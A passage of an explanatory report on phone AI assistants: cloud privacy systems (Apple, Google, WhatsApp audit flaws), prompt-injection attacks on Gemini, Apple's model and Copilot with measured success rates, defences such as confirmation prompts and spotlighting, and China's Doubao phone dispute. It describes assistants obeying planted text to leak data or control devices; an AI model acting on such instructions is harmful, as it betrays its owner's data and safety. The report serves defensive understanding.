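The first four depend heavily on the fifth, because outsiders who can't inspect the software have to trust Apple's description of what it does. Apple publishes each release within 90 days of adding it to the log, or sooner if an update replaces it. A server could therefore run a release for almost three months before anyone outside Apple had examined it. The log would preserve the evidence, so researchers could expose a bad release afterwards but might not stop it in time.

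Apple does more than most companies to help researchers. It offers a simulated server that runs on a Mac, publishes some source code and pays for reports of flaws. It also gave auditors and selected researchers early access, according to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. But researchers can't compile the source code into exactly the program that Apple runs, so they have to study the finished program, which is much slower.

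Dittmar and colleagues sent the servers more than 40,000 requests and found that Apple's devices follow the published design. The answers never depended on earlier requests, as one would expect if the servers delete everything, but a server that kept a copy without using it would produce the same result.

The researchers found several smaller faults in Apple's system. The servers accepted some "one-time" tokens between two and five times. A value in the tokens could also let a server recognise that several requests came from the same device, though not whose device it was. The servers also skipped a signature check that appears in Apple's published source code. None of these faults exposed what anyone had asked, but the missing check shows that reading the source code isn't enough to know how the live system behaves. The researchers reported all their findings to Apple, which clarified its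 documentation but did not change the system.

### Apple's requests on Google's servers

Until 2026, Private Cloud Compute ran only on Apple's own chips in Apple's own data centres. On 8 June, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it would run new AI features on Google's cloud, using models it had built with Gemini technology. This may be partly because Private Cloud Compute's existing model scored well below the best competing models on general-knowledge questions in tests that ended in March. The move to Google's cloud covers "the most demanding tasks", including those in which the model uses other software. Apple doesn't name Siri AI, but the description fits the assistant's harder requests well.

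Google now has physical control of some Private Cloud Compute servers, so Apple had to change how it protects them. These servers use Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip, each with its own protections. Apple records every Google machine in a ledger that can be added to but not altered. At least two independent vendors must vouch for the software on any component that could leak personal data, so an untrustworthy Google chip should not be enough on its own to expose that data. Apple still approves all Private Cloud Compute software, and its devices reject any software it hasn't approved.

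If all this works, Google has less control over the data than the phrase "Google's servers" suggests. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) adds that Apple and Google made the underlying host software open source so that others can inspect it.

Apple wrote that the Google-hosted servers would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during the summer preview, but did not say which protections would come last. People who tried the preview therefore sent requests to a system that did not yet meet Apple's full standard. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Apple and Google had not disclosed the servers' locations, and that an updated security guide would follow later in the year.

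From July, iPhones with iOS 26 or iOS 27 asked owners for permission before using features that send data to Google's cloud, according to *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (Christoffel, 2026). Some apps on iOS 26 were already using Google's servers by then. Dittmar and colleagues could not find a similar choice for data sent to Apple's own data centres.

### Google's system and Samsung's switch

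Google announced a similar system for its Gemini models in November 2025. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), an assistant that anticipates what its owner needs has to process things like screen content and "end-to-end encrypted messages", and Google wants to do this with models too large to run on a phone.

Google also uses outside relays, anonymous tokens and servers that its staff can't log in to. It differs from Apple mainly in who checks the attestation. An iPhone itself compares the server's software with the public log. In Google's 2025 design, the phone checked only that the server could use a particular secret key, and Google's internal systems decided which servers could use that key. Google published fingerprints of the software and planned to let outside experts inspect the attestations, but had not yet done so.

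Google hired the security company NCC Group, whose reviewers spent 100 working days on the design. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) concluded that users get strong protection from a rogue employee, but that the data could still reach outsiders if Google, "as a whole organization", decided to let it. The reviewers considered this unavoidable. The chips that run the model have to process the data unencrypted, and whoever designs the chips could build in a way to extract it. Methods of computing on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow for a language model. Apple has the same power over the servers it builds itself.

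The review also found that an attacker who watched the timing of traffic through the relay might be able to work out who had sent a request. Google replied that the number of people using the system at once makes this difficult. NCC did not examine the AMD-based platform that protects Google's front-end servers, or the phone apps that use the system. NCC is also not wholly independent, since Google paid for the review and an NCC employee later signed Google's post against the EU's Android measures.

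Google may be planning to store more personal data. Trail of Bits, a security firm, lists a September 2026 audit of a part of Private AI Compute called Secure Server-Side Memory, a name that suggests the system will keep this data between requests. If so, Google will have to protect that data, a problem Apple avoids by keeping none.

Samsung's "Process data only on device" switch is cruder and much easier to understand. When it is on, Galaxy AI features don't send data to a server, so using them doesn't require trusting an attestation, a relay or a log. Features that need a server are unavailable.

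### Twenty-eight flaws in WhatsApp's system

Meta built a system called Private Processing to summarise WhatsApp messages without letting Meta read them. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) reports that Meta extended the system in May 2026 to private chats with its assistant, Meta AI. WhatsApp is an ordinary app, but Private Processing uses the same kind of AMD protection as Google's front-end servers, and outsiders know an unusual amount about its past flaws.

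Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) reports on 12 weeks of audit work before the launch. The auditors found 28 issues, of which eight were high severity, four medium, four low and twelve informational. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* explains four of the serious ones.

- The server loaded some settings after it had taken the fingerprint of its software. A malicious Meta employee could have used those settings to add code that copied every message, and phones would still have seen a valid attestation. Meta now restricts what the settings can contain.
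- The fingerprint also left out the tables that describe the server's hardware. An attacker could have invented a device in those tables and used it to read the protected memory. Meta's software now verifies the tables when the server starts.
- WhatsApp trusted the server's own report of which security patches it had. A compromised server could have lied about this, so the app now checks a certificate that AMD has signed.
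- Nothing in an attestation showed when the server had made it. Someone who broke into one server once could have reused its attestation to impersonate a genuine server indefinitely. Meta now ties each attestation to a single connection.

Before the launch, Meta fixed 16 issues completely and four partly. It chose not to fix the other eight, which were all rated low severity or informational. Trail of Bits doesn't report that anyone exploited the flaws. It thinks trusted execution environments can support private AI features if developers get hundreds of details right, but it expects other companies to make similar mistakes.

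In each of these four cases, an attacker could have read messages while the phone's check still passed. An attestation covers only the things it measures, and neither the phone nor its owner can detect whether something that should be measured has been left out.

### Physical attacks and the breaches of November 2026

A trusted execution environment (TEE) separates the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it, as Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* explains. Someone who rents a server from Microsoft, for example, can rely on Intel or AMD to keep Microsoft out of their data. In 2025, researchers showed that this protection is weaker against an attacker with physical access to the server. They defeated it on Intel and AMD servers with inexpensive hardware fitted between the processor and its memory.

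These attacks matter most when the adversary is the data centre's operator, which a TEE is supposed to keep out, because the operator can open a server and few criminals could get inside to do so. An attacker could also extract the signing keys from a chip at home and use them to forge attestations. Apple's ledger of Google machines should help against such forgeries, because a chip bought elsewhere wouldn't be on it. Meta likewise had to add controls over which processors WhatsApp trusts.

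Attackers have also got into live services without touching the hardware. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two cases at small companies that sell access to AI models running inside TEEs. At Phala, attackers reached a server running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, an attacker ran malicious code between 6 and 8 November by combining a flaw in the company's software with one in an open-source program inside the TEE. NEAR AI had never set a password on that program's controls.

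An outside company had been reviewing NEAR AI's software since July and had pointed out the missing password, but it missed the two steps the attacker used. Miller also describes a flaw in the encryption of Venice, which resells such services. Four volunteer reviews, including his own, had missed it.

These companies are much smaller than Apple or Google, and their failures are weak evidence of how well Private Cloud Compute works. But they give reason to doubt that publishing software is enough. In the NEAR AI case, the attacker got in even though the code and the warning were both public.

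### The objections of EFF and Signal

In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) set out EFF's doubts about whether a trusted execution environment (TEE) on a messaging company's server can replace end-to-end encryption's mathematical guarantee that the company can't read a message. They are less worried when the device does all the computing.

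Signal's main objection, that the platform makers would still decide how much privacy to provide, also applies to future versions of the software. A new release of Private Cloud Compute needs only Apple's signature and an entry in Apple's log. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) similarly argued, soon after Apple announced the system, that attestation gives users limited assurance if Apple effectively owns the keys behind it. The Google-hosted servers may be slightly better in this respect, because other companies also have to vouch for the software.

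Apple could not easily hide a change to the server software, since phones would reject a release that wasn't in the log. It could more easily hide a change to the phone's software. Apple writes the program that checks the log, and it could also write one that copies a message before encrypting it. The servers' design matters little if the phone sends data elsewhere. In tests in 2025, Magid found that Siri sent WhatsApp messages to Apple's older servers, not to Private Cloud Compute.

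Owners also have trouble seeing when data leaves their device. They can look up requests to Private Cloud Compute in a log on their Apple device, and Pixel phones list requests to Private AI Compute in their network logs. Owners can check these logs afterwards, but they get no warning before the assistant sends a friend's message to a data centre, and the friend sees no record of it.

Others reject the idea more firmly. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, an article by dkg published by the ACLU, an American civil liberties group, describes AI systems as a fundamental risk to the confidentiality of encrypted messages. dkg writes that confidential cloud computing has "shaky foundations" when the adversary is as powerful as Meta, and he advises running the AI on the device or leaving it out of the chat.

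### The academic test

In 2024, Knodel and eight colleagues asked whether an AI model can process encrypted messages without breaking the promise of end-to-end encryption. Under that promise, nobody outside the conversation may learn anything about a message, not even whether it contains a particular word. An ordinary cloud assistant that summarises a chat breaks that promise.

In the March 2025 revision of their paper, Knodel and colleagues make four recommendations. Companies should never use encrypted messages to train models shared between users. They should process messages on the device where possible; if they use a server, nobody else must be able to see or use the messages without breaking the encryption, and the company must use them only to answer that user's requests. Messaging companies shouldn't advertise end-to-end encryption without qualification if a third party's AI uses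 the messages by default. AI features should generally be off until the user opts in, and companies should consider the consent of everyone in a group chat.

Private Cloud Compute comes close to meeting the conditions for servers, as long as the hardware and software work as Apple describes. It does less well on consent, because only the owner opts in to Siri AI, not the other people in a chat. The recommendation about advertising is also a poor fit for built-in assistants, because it is directed at the messaging company. Signal could describe its encryption accurately even if the phone's operating system sent the same messages to a server.

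### Compared with an ordinary server

TEEs look much better when compared with an ordinary cloud service than with a phone that sends nothing, which is the comparison most of these criticisms make. Apple points out that an ordinary provider can start logging requests by accident when it updates its software. An engineer dealing with an outage can copy live data, and so can a criminal who steals the engineer's password. Outsiders would have no way to find out. Private Cloud Compute servers have no login for a thief to use, and any new logging would have to appear in software that Apple publishes.

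Ordinary services also deliberately store much of what users send them. By default, for example, Google keeps Gemini chats for 18 months, and human reviewers read some of them. If a TEE deletes a request within seconds, no copy is left for reviewers to read, hackers to steal or courts to demand later.

Some people with strong records on privacy think the approach is worth pursuing. *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moxie Marlinspike, who founded Signal, now runs Confer, a chatbot whose conversations only the user can read. Miller reports that OpenAI said in November it was also testing private processing.

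EFF is right that a TEE is a poor substitute for on-device processing when the phone can do the task itself. If the task needs a larger model, the owner has to choose between a TEE, an ordinary server and going without. A TEE is clearly better than an ordinary server, though someone whose messages could get a source arrested may sensibly go without.

| Who wants the data | Processing on the device | Processing in a TEE | Ordinary cloud processing |
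|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor | Gets no copy unless it changes the device's software | Should not see the data, but could change the software or hardware, with some risk of discovery | Can read the data and keep it for as long as its policy allows |
| An outside attacker | Has to get into each device | Has to find a flaw in the protected system, and should then get only new requests | May get stored records of many people from one break-in |
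| A state | Has to seize the device or make the vendor change its software | Finds little stored data to demand, but could order a change to the software | Can order the vendor to hand over what it has stored |
| Someone holding the unlocked device | Can read what the device stores | Can read what the device stores | Can read what the device stores, and often the history in the owner's account |

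A TEE does nothing about someone holding the unlocked device, because deleting a request from the server leaves Siri's history on the phone.

One request can also use all three kinds of processing. If an owner asks Siri AI for a café near a friend's hospital, the phone may find the hospital's name in a message, and Private Cloud Compute may work out what to look up. The search, with the hospital's name in it, may then go to Apple's ordinary servers, where the name would have only as much protection as any other search. Apple stores search requests there unless the owner has turned that off.

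## Whether outsiders can turn the assistant against its owner

Private Cloud Compute and similar systems are designed to prevent the company that runs the servers from seeing an owner's messages. They offer no protection if the assistant itself sends the messages to a stranger. An outsider can make it do this through prompt injection, which means putting an instruction into text that the assistant will read.

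A language model receives the vendor's rules, the owner's request and any text fetched to answer it as one sequence of words, and it can't reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from other text. If an owner asks for a summary of the day's email and one email contains a sentence addressed to the assistant, the model may act on that sentence as if the owner had typed it. An attacker can do this without touching the phone, by sending an email or posting a product review that the assistant reads while carrying out the owner's request.

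Apple's *Secure your app* (2026), a talk for developers, describes two possible results of an attack. The attacker may change the details of an action the owner requested, so that a message meant for the owner's mother goes to the attacker. Or the attacker may change the action itself. An assistant asked to summarise an email could open a web address with the email's text attached, which sends the text to whoever runs the site.

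The danger is greatest when an assistant can see private data, reads text from strangers and can communicate with the outside world. A chatbot with no access to the owner's mail has little to leak, and an ordinary mail program doesn't follow instructions in the mail it displays. A built-in assistant is designed to do all three. Apple postponed a more personal Siri in March 2025. In *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features*, Willison had a hunch that security was the reason, and called the planned abilities "the worst possible combination for prompt injection attacks". Apple now teaches developers his description of this danger, the "lethal trifecta", but widens the third condition to any action with side effects, such as deleting a photo.

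The app sandbox doesn't stop this, because it checks which program is requesting data, not who prompted the request. The owner has given Gemini access to the calendar, and Gemini still has that access when it follows a stranger's instruction. The attacker doesn't need malware on the phone or a flaw in the operating system.

### The calendar invitations that hijacked Gemini

In the best-known demonstration, *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Gemini's website, its mobile app and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. The attacker needed only the victim's email address. Most of the attacks began with a calendar invitation that had instructions in its title. Google Calendar can add invitations from anyone, and the researchers think most people leave it set that way.

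The attack began only when the owner asked Gemini about upcoming events and Gemini read the planted title along with the real appointments. Google had tried to limit the damage from such text by preventing the part of Gemini that reads the calendar from launching the part that controls the owner's home. But the calendar part passed what it read to a central model that could launch either. The planted text instructed the central model to wait until the owner next said something ordinary, such as "thanks", and then act.

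In this way the researchers opened windows, switched on a boiler and lights, deleted an appointment and started a Zoom call that streamed the owner's video. They also made an Android phone send the titles of six meetings or the subject line of an email to a server they controlled, by opening web addresses that contained the text. The attacks that launched other apps worked only on Android.

Nassi and colleagues describe all 14 of their scenarios as demonstrated, but they infer three of them from other results. Those three are phishing, lasting disinformation and a worm that would email itself to the victim's contacts.

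They rated each scenario by combining the possible harm with the ease of the attack, a method they adapted from the car industry. Four scenarios were critical (the video stream, the open windows, the stolen emails and the worm), two were very high and four were high. Ten of the 14 were therefore high or above, which is 71%, although the paper gives 73%. Nearly all the attacks counted as "very likely", which here means that someone with a computing degree and a laptop could prepare one in a day. The ratings are good evidence that the attacks were easy to attempt, but they don't measure how often an attempt worked or how many people would make one.

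The researchers told Google about the attacks in February 2025. Google extended its confirmation prompts to risky operations that involve Workspace data, several apps or connected devices. It also improved its handling of suspicious links and its classifiers, which are programs that look for planted instructions. Google says it then reran the original attacks, with many variations, and that its defences held. In its statement, Google calls the scenarios "theoretical", although the attacks had opened windows.

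Nassi and colleagues estimate that the defences they propose would reduce every risk to medium or lower, but they did not test this by attacking the repaired Gemini. They also assumed that, with these defences in place, an attacker would need expertise in AI, a cluster of specialised processors and months of work. More recent tests on phone agents give reason to doubt that assumption.

### Tests of Apple's and Microsoft's systems

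The closest published test of Apple's system targeted the small on-device language model that Apple provides for apps, not Siri. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* combined a string of characters that looks like gibberish to people with a way of disguising text from Apple's filters. Across 100 random prompts, the attack made the model produce the researchers' chosen result 76% of the time. RSAC told Apple about the attack in October 2025, and Apple strengthened its protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4.

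RSAC warns that an attacker could have reached health data or family videos through apps that used the model, but this is an inference. The example it published only made the model swear at the user. RSAC also estimates that 100,000 to a million people used vulnerable apps, a rough figure based on the number of App Store reviews.

Microsoft's clearest case involves the Copilot it sells to businesses with its Office programs, not the one in Windows. In June 2025 the company Aim Security disclosed an attack it called EchoLeak. While answering an employee's unrelated question, Copilot could find a malicious email and leak private data by putting it in the address of an image that loaded automatically. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers and said it had affected no customers.

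No one appears to have published a comparable test of Siri AI, or of Gemini Intelligence operating apps on a phone.

### How often phone agents obey planted text

Researchers have tested many similar agents on simulated Android phones. *MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes 142 tasks in 13 apps. In each task, the owner's request was harmless, but something the agent would naturally read, such as a text message, a web page, an invoice or a reply from an outside tool, contained a malicious instruction. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent carried out all or part of the instruction, and excluded runs in which the agent got lost before reaching it.

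Gemini 3 Pro did worst, obeying the planted instruction in 66.9% of the tasks that counted and resisting it while finishing the owner's task in only 30%. More capable models weren't safer in this test, partly because they got far enough through a task to do harm. Letting Gemini 3 Flash reason at length before acting raised the attacks' success rate from 51.2% to 57.9%, and the model partly completed some attacks that it would otherwise have abandoned.

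In a simpler test, reported in *MIRAGE*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) put malicious text into 1,111 screenshots from ten popular apps, in places where ordinary users can write. They then asked five small or older models to choose the next tap. The models chose the tap the attacker wanted 23% to 30% of the time. Amazon, with its long customer reviews, was the riskiest app.

In both tests the researchers fixed the attack in advance. *MobileProbe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can understate the danger. Ready-made attacks from earlier tests worked on a Gemini 3.1 Pro agent only 6.8% of the time. The researchers then used software that watched the agent's route through the apps, chose the page where planted text would matter most and rewrote the text after each failure. It succeeded in 85.1% of the tasks within 15 tries, averaging about eight. Without the rewriting, the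 rate fell to 28.5%.

Nearly half of those tasks used a fake dialog box in a tampered app, where a tap on "Accept" counted as a successful attack. But attacks in ordinary text, such as an email or a post, had similar success rates, at 10.6% for ready-made attacks and 81.8% for adapted ones.

Jin and colleagues also found that agents often miss an attack by taking a different route. When an expert chose where to put the malicious text, the agent never saw it in between 12% and 23% of the tasks. A test that counts those runs as safe overstates how well the agent resists attacks.

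| Model operating the phone | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Chen and colleagues | 66.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Chen and colleagues | 57.9%, or 41.5% with a warning in its instructions |
| Qwen3.5 | Chen and colleagues | 51.6%, or 37.0% with a warning |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Chen and colleagues | 47.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | Guo and colleagues | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Jin and colleagues | 6.8% ready-made, 85.1% adapted |
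| GUI-Owl 1.5 (8B) | Jin and colleagues | 34.5% ready-made, 85.1% adapted |

These figures come from tests of models connected to research software, without the confirmation prompts and filters that Google and Apple add to their products. Several of the models were about a year old by December 2026. The rates for a finished assistant should be lower, but nobody outside the companies seems to know by how much.

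GUI-Owl is small enough to run on a phone. It obeyed the ready-made attacks five times as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro did, but it did no worse against adapted attacks. Processing a message on the device may therefore hide it from the vendor but also make it easier for an amateur to steal.

The risk also depends on how the assistant reads an app. *Not an A11y* (2026) studied an agent that operates Android through the accessibility service, as downloaded agents can, and found that planted text could hijack it whether it ran on Gemma 4 or Qwen 3.6. Giving the agent screenshots as well helped only sometimes. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, instructions hidden in a tool's structured reply worked least often. That is weak evidence for Siri AI's approach, which relies on actions that apps offer rather than on imitated taps.

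### From one attempt to two hundred

A low success rate can still be dangerous if the assistant reads enough malicious items. Suppose each item has a 1% chance of working and an assistant reads 200 of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99 to the 200th power, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%.

Real attempts aren't independent. If a spammer sends 200 copies of the same text, an assistant that ignores the first will probably ignore the rest, so the chance that at least one succeeds may be much closer to 1% than to 87%.

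A determined attacker has better odds, because they can learn from failed attempts. If fifteen tries each had an independent 6.8% chance of success, at least one would work about 65% of the time, whereas the adapted attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 85.1%. The researchers could watch their agent fail. An attacker can't do that on a victim's phone, but can buy the same phone, practise on it until something works and then send the victim a single message.

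Millions of phones run the same assistant, so malicious text that works on one will probably work on many others until the vendor blocks it. A vendor that measures a 1% success rate could therefore see almost no harm for months and then a great deal in one day.

### Attacks outside research

No public report appears to describe a criminal or spy successfully using prompt injection against Siri, Gemini on a phone or Copilot in Windows. RSAC says it saw no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw it found in Apple's model.

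People are planting instructions for AI systems on the web. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for known types of prompt injection on public websites. The search used a collection that gathers two to three billion pages a month and leaves out social media, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. The article adds that the security company Forcepoint had separately found working examples. Google used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false alarms, SecurityWeek reported. Many of the remaining injections were pranks, attempts to rank higher in search results or attempts to keep AI agents away.

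A few sites contained malicious instructions for visiting assistants, such as to delete all the files on the user's machine. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as saying this was unlikely to work. The number of malicious cases Google detected rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to a summary of its report in daily.dev's *AI threats in the wild*. Without the totals, that could mean anything from a handful of new pages to thousands.

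Google's search found attempted attacks but did not identify any victims. It could not examine private email and calendars, where an attack like the one on Gemini would arrive, and it looked for known patterns, so it would have missed new ones. Victims may not notice an attack either, since they have little reason to look further if the assistant finishes their task. In tests by Jin and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro still finished the owner's task in 68.1% of the cases where an attack made it leak data or take an unwanted action during a task it could normally do.

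### Asking the owner first

Apple tells developers that stopping these attacks is still an open research problem. Gavish (2026) likewise writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that a company can't solve the problem once and move on. Apple and Google therefore combine several partial defences.

The strongest defense is probably a confirmation prompt, because the operating system can enforce it outside the model, where planted text has no influence. Before Siri AI runs an action, Apple's software estimates the risk based on what the action does, such as deleting something or sending data out, and what is happening on the device at that moment. If the risk is high, the action runs only if the owner approves it.

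Apple's example shows why it is hard to decide when an assistant should ask for confirmation. Even a timer can carry an attack, because an attacker's text could end up in its label. When the owner later asks Siri to list the timers, Siri reads the label and the attack starts again. Asking before every timer would be tiresome, and people who see too many prompts stop reading them. A prompt also has to show the right details, because an owner who sees "Send message to Mum?" will approve it even if the attacker has changed the phone number. Neither Apple nor Google appears to have published how often owners catch a malicious request.

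Google's public promise for Gemini Intelligence, a prompt before purchases, is narrower than the range of risky operations it described to Nassi and colleagues.

Developers can also prevent someone who picks up a locked phone from running an action through Siri by requiring the owner to unlock the phone first. Apple sets this rule for actions built on its templates, and developers can make it stricter but not weaker. For custom actions, developers have to set it themselves. NowSecure's *What AppSec Teams Need to Know About App Intents* (2026) warns that a configuration mistake could expose sensitive functions, though NowSecure sells tests for such mistakes.

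### Separating instructions from data

Another defence is to mark text from outside so that the model treats it as information, not orders. Apple calls this spotlighting and uses it in Siri AI together with confirmations, according to WWDC Index's *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026), a transcript of a session with Apple engineers. The marks are very easy to add, but they work only if the model follows them, and Apple concedes that an attacker could write text that cancels their effect.

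Chen and colleagues ran a similar test, adding a warning to the agent's instructions not to trust what it read in apps. Successful attacks fell from 51.6% to 37.0% for Qwen3.5 and from 57.9% to 41.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. Most of the improvement came from agents that stopped without finishing the task. Qwen3.5 stalled 20 times with the warning and twice without it. The researchers count this as a drawback, but it is a smaller problem than the attacks that still succeeded more than a third of the time. Most owners would rather have an unfinished task than a hijacked one, and the number of tasks the agents completed safely didn't fall.

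Nassi and colleagues suggest a stricter check. The assistant would work out its answer twice, once with the outside text and once without it, and if the two led to different actions, it would ask the owner. This would catch an invitation that makes the assistant open a window. It would also double much of the computing and interrupt many legitimate requests. If an owner asks Siri to put a friend's biopsy in the calendar, for example, the result ought to depend on the friend's message, so the check would interrupt that request.

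### Limiting the apps and filtering the text

Google's limit on which apps Gemini may operate reduces what an attacker can reach, but it also makes Gemini somewhat less convenient. The limit helps less when a single allowed app, such as email, can both deliver the attack and send data out. In Jin and colleagues' tests, adapted attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 77.8% of the tasks that stayed inside one app, compared with 90.8% of those that involved several. Requiring the owner's command before Gemini acts doesn't help much either, since the calendar attack took effect only after the owner asked a question.

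Filters are meant to detect malicious text before the model acts on it. They can work well against attacks that their makers have seen, but RSAC got past Apple's, and Google has not published an error rate for its own. Looking for text that seems out of place is unlikely to be enough, because Guo and colleagues found no relationship between how realistic people rated their altered screenshots and how well the attacks worked. Removing the clumsy fakes would leave attacks that work just as well. Filters also sometimes block harmless items. If a filter did this to one in a thousand, an owner who receives 100 items a day would lose one about every ten days.

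Apple also advises developers to remove sensitive details before the model receives them, because an assistant can't leak a card number it never received. But this also prevents the assistant from using the number, and software that removes such details, like Recall's filter, would probably miss a message about a biopsy.

Owners can limit the damage by disconnecting what they don't use, as Nassi and colleagues recommend. If someone who never asks Gemini to control the house disconnects it from the smart home, a planted invitation could no longer open the windows. The invitation could still reach the calendar and mail, which are what most people want an assistant for.

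## Whose permission an assistant needs

Confirmation prompts and lists of allowed apps let the phone's owner decide what an assistant may do. But an assistant that answers a chat message also uses another company's service and reads what other people wrote. Since December 2025, when ByteDance released an assistant that could operate other companies' apps without those companies' agreement, Chinese companies have argued about whose permission an assistant needs.

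### The first Doubao phone

ByteDance and ZTE launched the Nubia M153, a phone with the Doubao assistant built in, on 1 December 2025. They offered it to developers and people in the industry for 3,499 yuan (about $495), according to *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025). An owner could ask for the lowest price on a pair of shoes, and Doubao would search the shopping apps Taobao, JD.com and Pinduoduo in turn, collect any coupons and put the cheapest pair in the basket, so that the owner only had to pay. The first 30,000 phones sold out in a day, and one reseller asked 36,000 yuan for one, according to 虎嗅网's *豆包手机与超级App围墙的第二次交锋* (2026).

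Doubao could do this because ZTE gave it an Android permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which lets software send taps and key presses to any app as if they came from the touchscreen. Android reserves the permission for software signed with the manufacturer's private key, so the phone's owner can't grant it to a downloaded app, and Android doesn't ask the owner to approve it. ByteDance says Doubao uses the permission only with the user's explicit consent, but ByteDance's own software has to enforce that. Doubao also needs screenshots to know where to tap. Some accounts of the phone attribute this ability to INJECT_EVENTS too, but the permission covers only taps and key presses.

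Within days, WeChat began logging out people who used Doubao to operate it, warning them of an abnormal "login environment". WeChat, owned by Tencent, is China's main messaging app, and many people also use it to pay for things and book services. The Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank apps told customers to switch Doubao off before continuing. Taobao and the payment app Alipay, both part of the Alibaba group, also blocked Doubao.

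WeChat said it had taken no special action and that its existing security controls might have reacted to the assistant. That is a plausible explanation for the first logouts. But Pony Ma, Tencent's chief executive, later told staff that the company had always opposed sending recordings of users' screens to the cloud, which he called extremely unsafe and irresponsible.

ByteDance switched off Doubao's control of WeChat on the evening of 3 December. Two days later it announced more limits, according to TMTPost's *AI Assistant “Doubao” to Tighten Rules on Automated Smartphone Operations* (2025). Doubao temporarily stopped operating banking and payment apps. ByteDance also limited its use in games that rank players against each other, where an AI player would amount to cheating, and its use for farming rewards. Apps that pay people to check in every day gain nothing when software checks in for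 them.

### What DARKNAVY found

ByteDance said it did not store screen content in the cloud or use it to train models. But Sacks reports that when a Doubao task needs planning, the phone uploads an image of the screen to the cloud at each step.

DARKNAVY, a security research company, analysed ByteDance's Doubao assistant. PT Security's *AI‑powered smartphone* (2026), which summarises the findings, reports that Doubao takes a screenshot, compresses it and uploads it for analysis. Android lets app developers protect sensitive pages from screenshots, but not all of them do, and anything on an unprotected page may end up on ByteDance's servers.

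Critics accused ByteDance's assistant, Doubao, of using special permissions to capture even the protected keyboards in banking apps. ByteDance replied that Doubao uses Android's normal screenshot function, can't capture protected pages and takes screenshots only after the user gives an instruction, according to GMT8 Press. If so, a bank can prevent Doubao from capturing its pages by marking them as protected, but the customers of a small company that doesn't know about the setting remain exposed.

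In a widely shared video, a user found their bank balance on other devices where they had logged in to Doubao. Doubao may have mentioned the balance in a reply, which then appeared in the user's chat history on every device, so the video doesn't prove that ByteDance kept the screenshot. But a promise not to keep screenshots does little to protect the user if the balance is stored anyway.

ByteDance says in its privacy white paper that the phone uses trusted execution environments to protect such data, according to Phala's *Doubao Phone* (2025), a translation with commentary. Phala sells services based on the same technology. The design would make it harder for ByteDance's staff to read the images, but the white paper is the company's own account.

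DARKNAVY also found a short delay between when Doubao selects a button and when it taps. If the screen changes during that delay, Doubao may tap a different button and take an action that neither the owner nor the app's developer had agreed to.

*When AI starts to take actions*, a conference abstract by the DARKNAVY researcher Shi, describes steering an AI phone into carrying out an attacker's actions and reaching private messages and media despite the phone's safeguards. One technique still worked in February 2026, after the defences on the vendor's servers had changed. The abstract doesn't name the phone, but the description fits Doubao.

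### Authorised by the owner, or by the app

Li Liang, a vice-president of ByteDance's video app Douyin, argued that the assistant's use of data is lawful because the owner has authorised the assistant. To call a taxi, Doubao needs the owner's location, a map and a ride-hailing app, just as a navigation app needs the phone's location. According to 心月 (2025), Li said ByteDance had disclosed every permission in its white paper and that using data does not breach privacy if the user agrees. He added that the preview was not meant for ordinary consumers. ByteDance also called for protecting people's lawful right to use AI, according to China Daily (2025).

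This argument has some force, as does the objection to blocks that users can't lift. But owners can accept only their own risks, and app developers say that they bear some of the risks too.

Fraud is the best example. *Blind Gods and Broken Screens* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a Tsinghua University security analysis of Doubao, points out that an assistant has no cryptographic way to prove to an app what it is. The app can't tell whether a tap comes from a person or a program. Malware that empties bank accounts also imitates taps, so a bank has to block the assistant or weaken its defences against criminals. Telling the device's owner about the permission doesn't solve the bank's problem.

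Zou and colleagues propose giving each assistant an identity that apps can check. A bank could then recognise Doubao and let it read a balance but not make a transfer. The identity would also make it easier for a shop to block a competitor's assistant.

Liability is also unsettled. If Doubao sends money to the wrong person, the owner might blame ByteDance, ZTE or the bank, and each could blame another. Pradeep Reddy Varakantham, a computer scientist at Singapore Management University, raised this problem in an interview with the university and was surprised that ZTE had granted such deep access without the app developers' consent. ByteDance reduced the danger by leaving payments and identity checks to the owner, but an assistant can still order the wrong medicine or send a message to the wrong colleague.

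The apps' terms of use are a weaker argument. WeChat's terms forbid using it through software Tencent has not authorised, and Amazon relied on its own terms when it sued Perplexity in November 2025 over an AI agent that shopped for users. Such terms may be enforceable, but each company writes its own and can forbid harmless things as well as dangerous ones.

### The money on both sides

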